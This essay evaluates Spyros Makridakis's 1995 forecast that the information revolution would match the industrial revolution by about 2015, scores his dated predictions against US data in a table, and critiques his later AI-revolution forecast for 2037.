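The checklist can be tried on a forecast that the earlier cases don't cover. *The Forthcoming Information Revolution* (Makridakis, 1995) predicted that by around 2015 the information revolution would reach about the same stage as the industrial revolution had in 1995. It also predicted that people would shop, work, study and entertain themselves through computer networks.

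His mapping looks precise. Makridakis's working paper of the same year places events from the two revolutions side by side, beginning with Thomas Newcomen's steam engine of 1712 and the ENIAC computer of 1946. If computing moves p times as fast as industry did, an industrial event in year s has its counterpart in

T(s) = 1946 + (s − 1712) / p

According to the paper, a third of homes had electricity by 1919 and a personal computer by 1993. Computing therefore took 47 years to reach a stage that industry took 207 years to reach. The ratio, p, is 4.4, which means the information revolution would match the industrial world of 1995 in 2010. But the paper also pairs the car (1890) with Apple's computer (1977). That pair gives a p of 5.7 and moves the date to 1995, which would mean that the information revolution had already caught up when the paper was written. None of the pairs gives a date as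 late as 2015.

The working paper provides a metric for "the same stage of development" by predicting that computers would by 2015 have improved firms' productivity as much as the industrial revolution had. It also gives a plausible reason why the gains would take time. Many people in 1995 complained that office productivity had not improved despite heavy spending on computers. Makridakis answered that firms had waited more than 20 years for their investments in electricity to pay off, because factories had to be redesigned around electric motors. Offices would similarly need time to reorganize around computers.

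The most important difference is that a company can copy software almost for free, whereas every car and refrigerator has to be built in a factory. One successful company can therefore serve much of the world with few employees. The telephone, which was on his own list of important inventions, is a good alternative analogy. Its history in the United States led to decades of dominance by one company, AT&T. He did not say what observation would show that his analogy had failed, but several of his predictions have dates, so they can be checked.

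| Prediction | Date | What happened in the United States | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers start to bring major productivity gains | About 2000 | Growth in output per hour rose from about 1.5 percent a year in 1973–1995 to 2.8 percent in 1995–2004 | Right |
| Productivity gains match those of the industrial revolution | 2015 | Growth fell to about 1.3 percent a year after 2004 | Wrong |
| Computers and communications are in widespread use | 2000s | Most people were online by 2009 | Right |
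| Shopping by computer is widespread | 2000s | About half of adults had bought something online by 2007, but online sales were only about 4 percent of retail sales in 2009 | Depends on the metric |
| Working from home through computers is widespread | 2000s | About a fifth of workers did some work at home in 2003, with or without a computer | Mostly wrong |
| Unattended factories are common | 2000s | A few factories could run without workers for long periods | Wrong |
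| Expert systems, which apply rules taken from human specialists, are widespread | 2000s | Companies had largely lost interest in them | Wrong |

A trend line drawn in 1995 would have missed the acceleration in productivity growth that the history of electricity suggested. But output per hour then rose by only about 50 percent in 20 years from all causes together. The working paper's own figures for developed countries show output per person rising almost sixfold between 1890 and 1990. The mechanism was probably real, but the forecasts greatly overestimated its effect.

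More than twenty years later, Makridakis assessed his own forecast in *The Forthcoming Artificial Intelligence (AI) Revolution*. He admitted that he had underestimated the internet and failed to foresee search engines, social networks and smartphones. He also noted, correctly, that people could now use a computer for every service he had listed, including video calls, banking, music and medical advice, and could do so wirelessly.

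In other places he was too generous. He counted unattended factories as a success, although his own figures show that 14 percent of American workers were still in manufacturing in 2014, compared with 17 percent in 1995. He cited Amazon passing Walmart as the most valuable American retailer as evidence for online shopping. But market value depends on what investors expect, and he reported that Walmart's revenue was still 4.5 times as large as Amazon's. He also replaced the expert systems in the 1995 table with big data in the new one. In each case he chose the measure of success after he knew the outcome.

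Makridakis was least accurate about the structure of industry, where the differences between the two cases mattered most. The history of the telephone would have been a better guide there. In 1995 he argued that the disadvantages of large companies outweighed their economies of scale. He also expected customers to buy directly from producers worldwide, avoiding "all intermediaries", and thought that easy price comparison would squeeze profits, as it had for airlines. Customers did get easy comparisons, but largely from new intermediaries such as Google and Amazon. By the end of 2016, he reports, Apple, Google, Amazon and Facebook were worth $1.9 trillion with only 458,000 employees, and they had bought more than 400 other companies.

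He then used the same method for AI, adding a third column to the table. The column starts with a neural network that could read handwritten digits in 1990 and ends with AlphaGo's victory over a champion at the board game Go in 2016. He predicts widespread computer translation and self-driving cars in the 2020s and machines with human intelligence in the 2030s, and he expects the AI revolution to be the dominant force in business by 2037. Computer translation is already widespread. Self-driving taxis operate in some cities, but people still drive nearly all cars.

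The date of 2037 has the same weakness as 2015. Both are 20 years after he was writing or publishing, which is a convenient horizon for business planning but doesn't follow from the history of steam engines or computers. In the table, AI covers in 26 years what took computing 47, so AI should reach computing's 2015 stage in about 2028. The prediction about self-driving cars is easier to test, because it will have failed if people still drive nearly all cars at the end of 2029.
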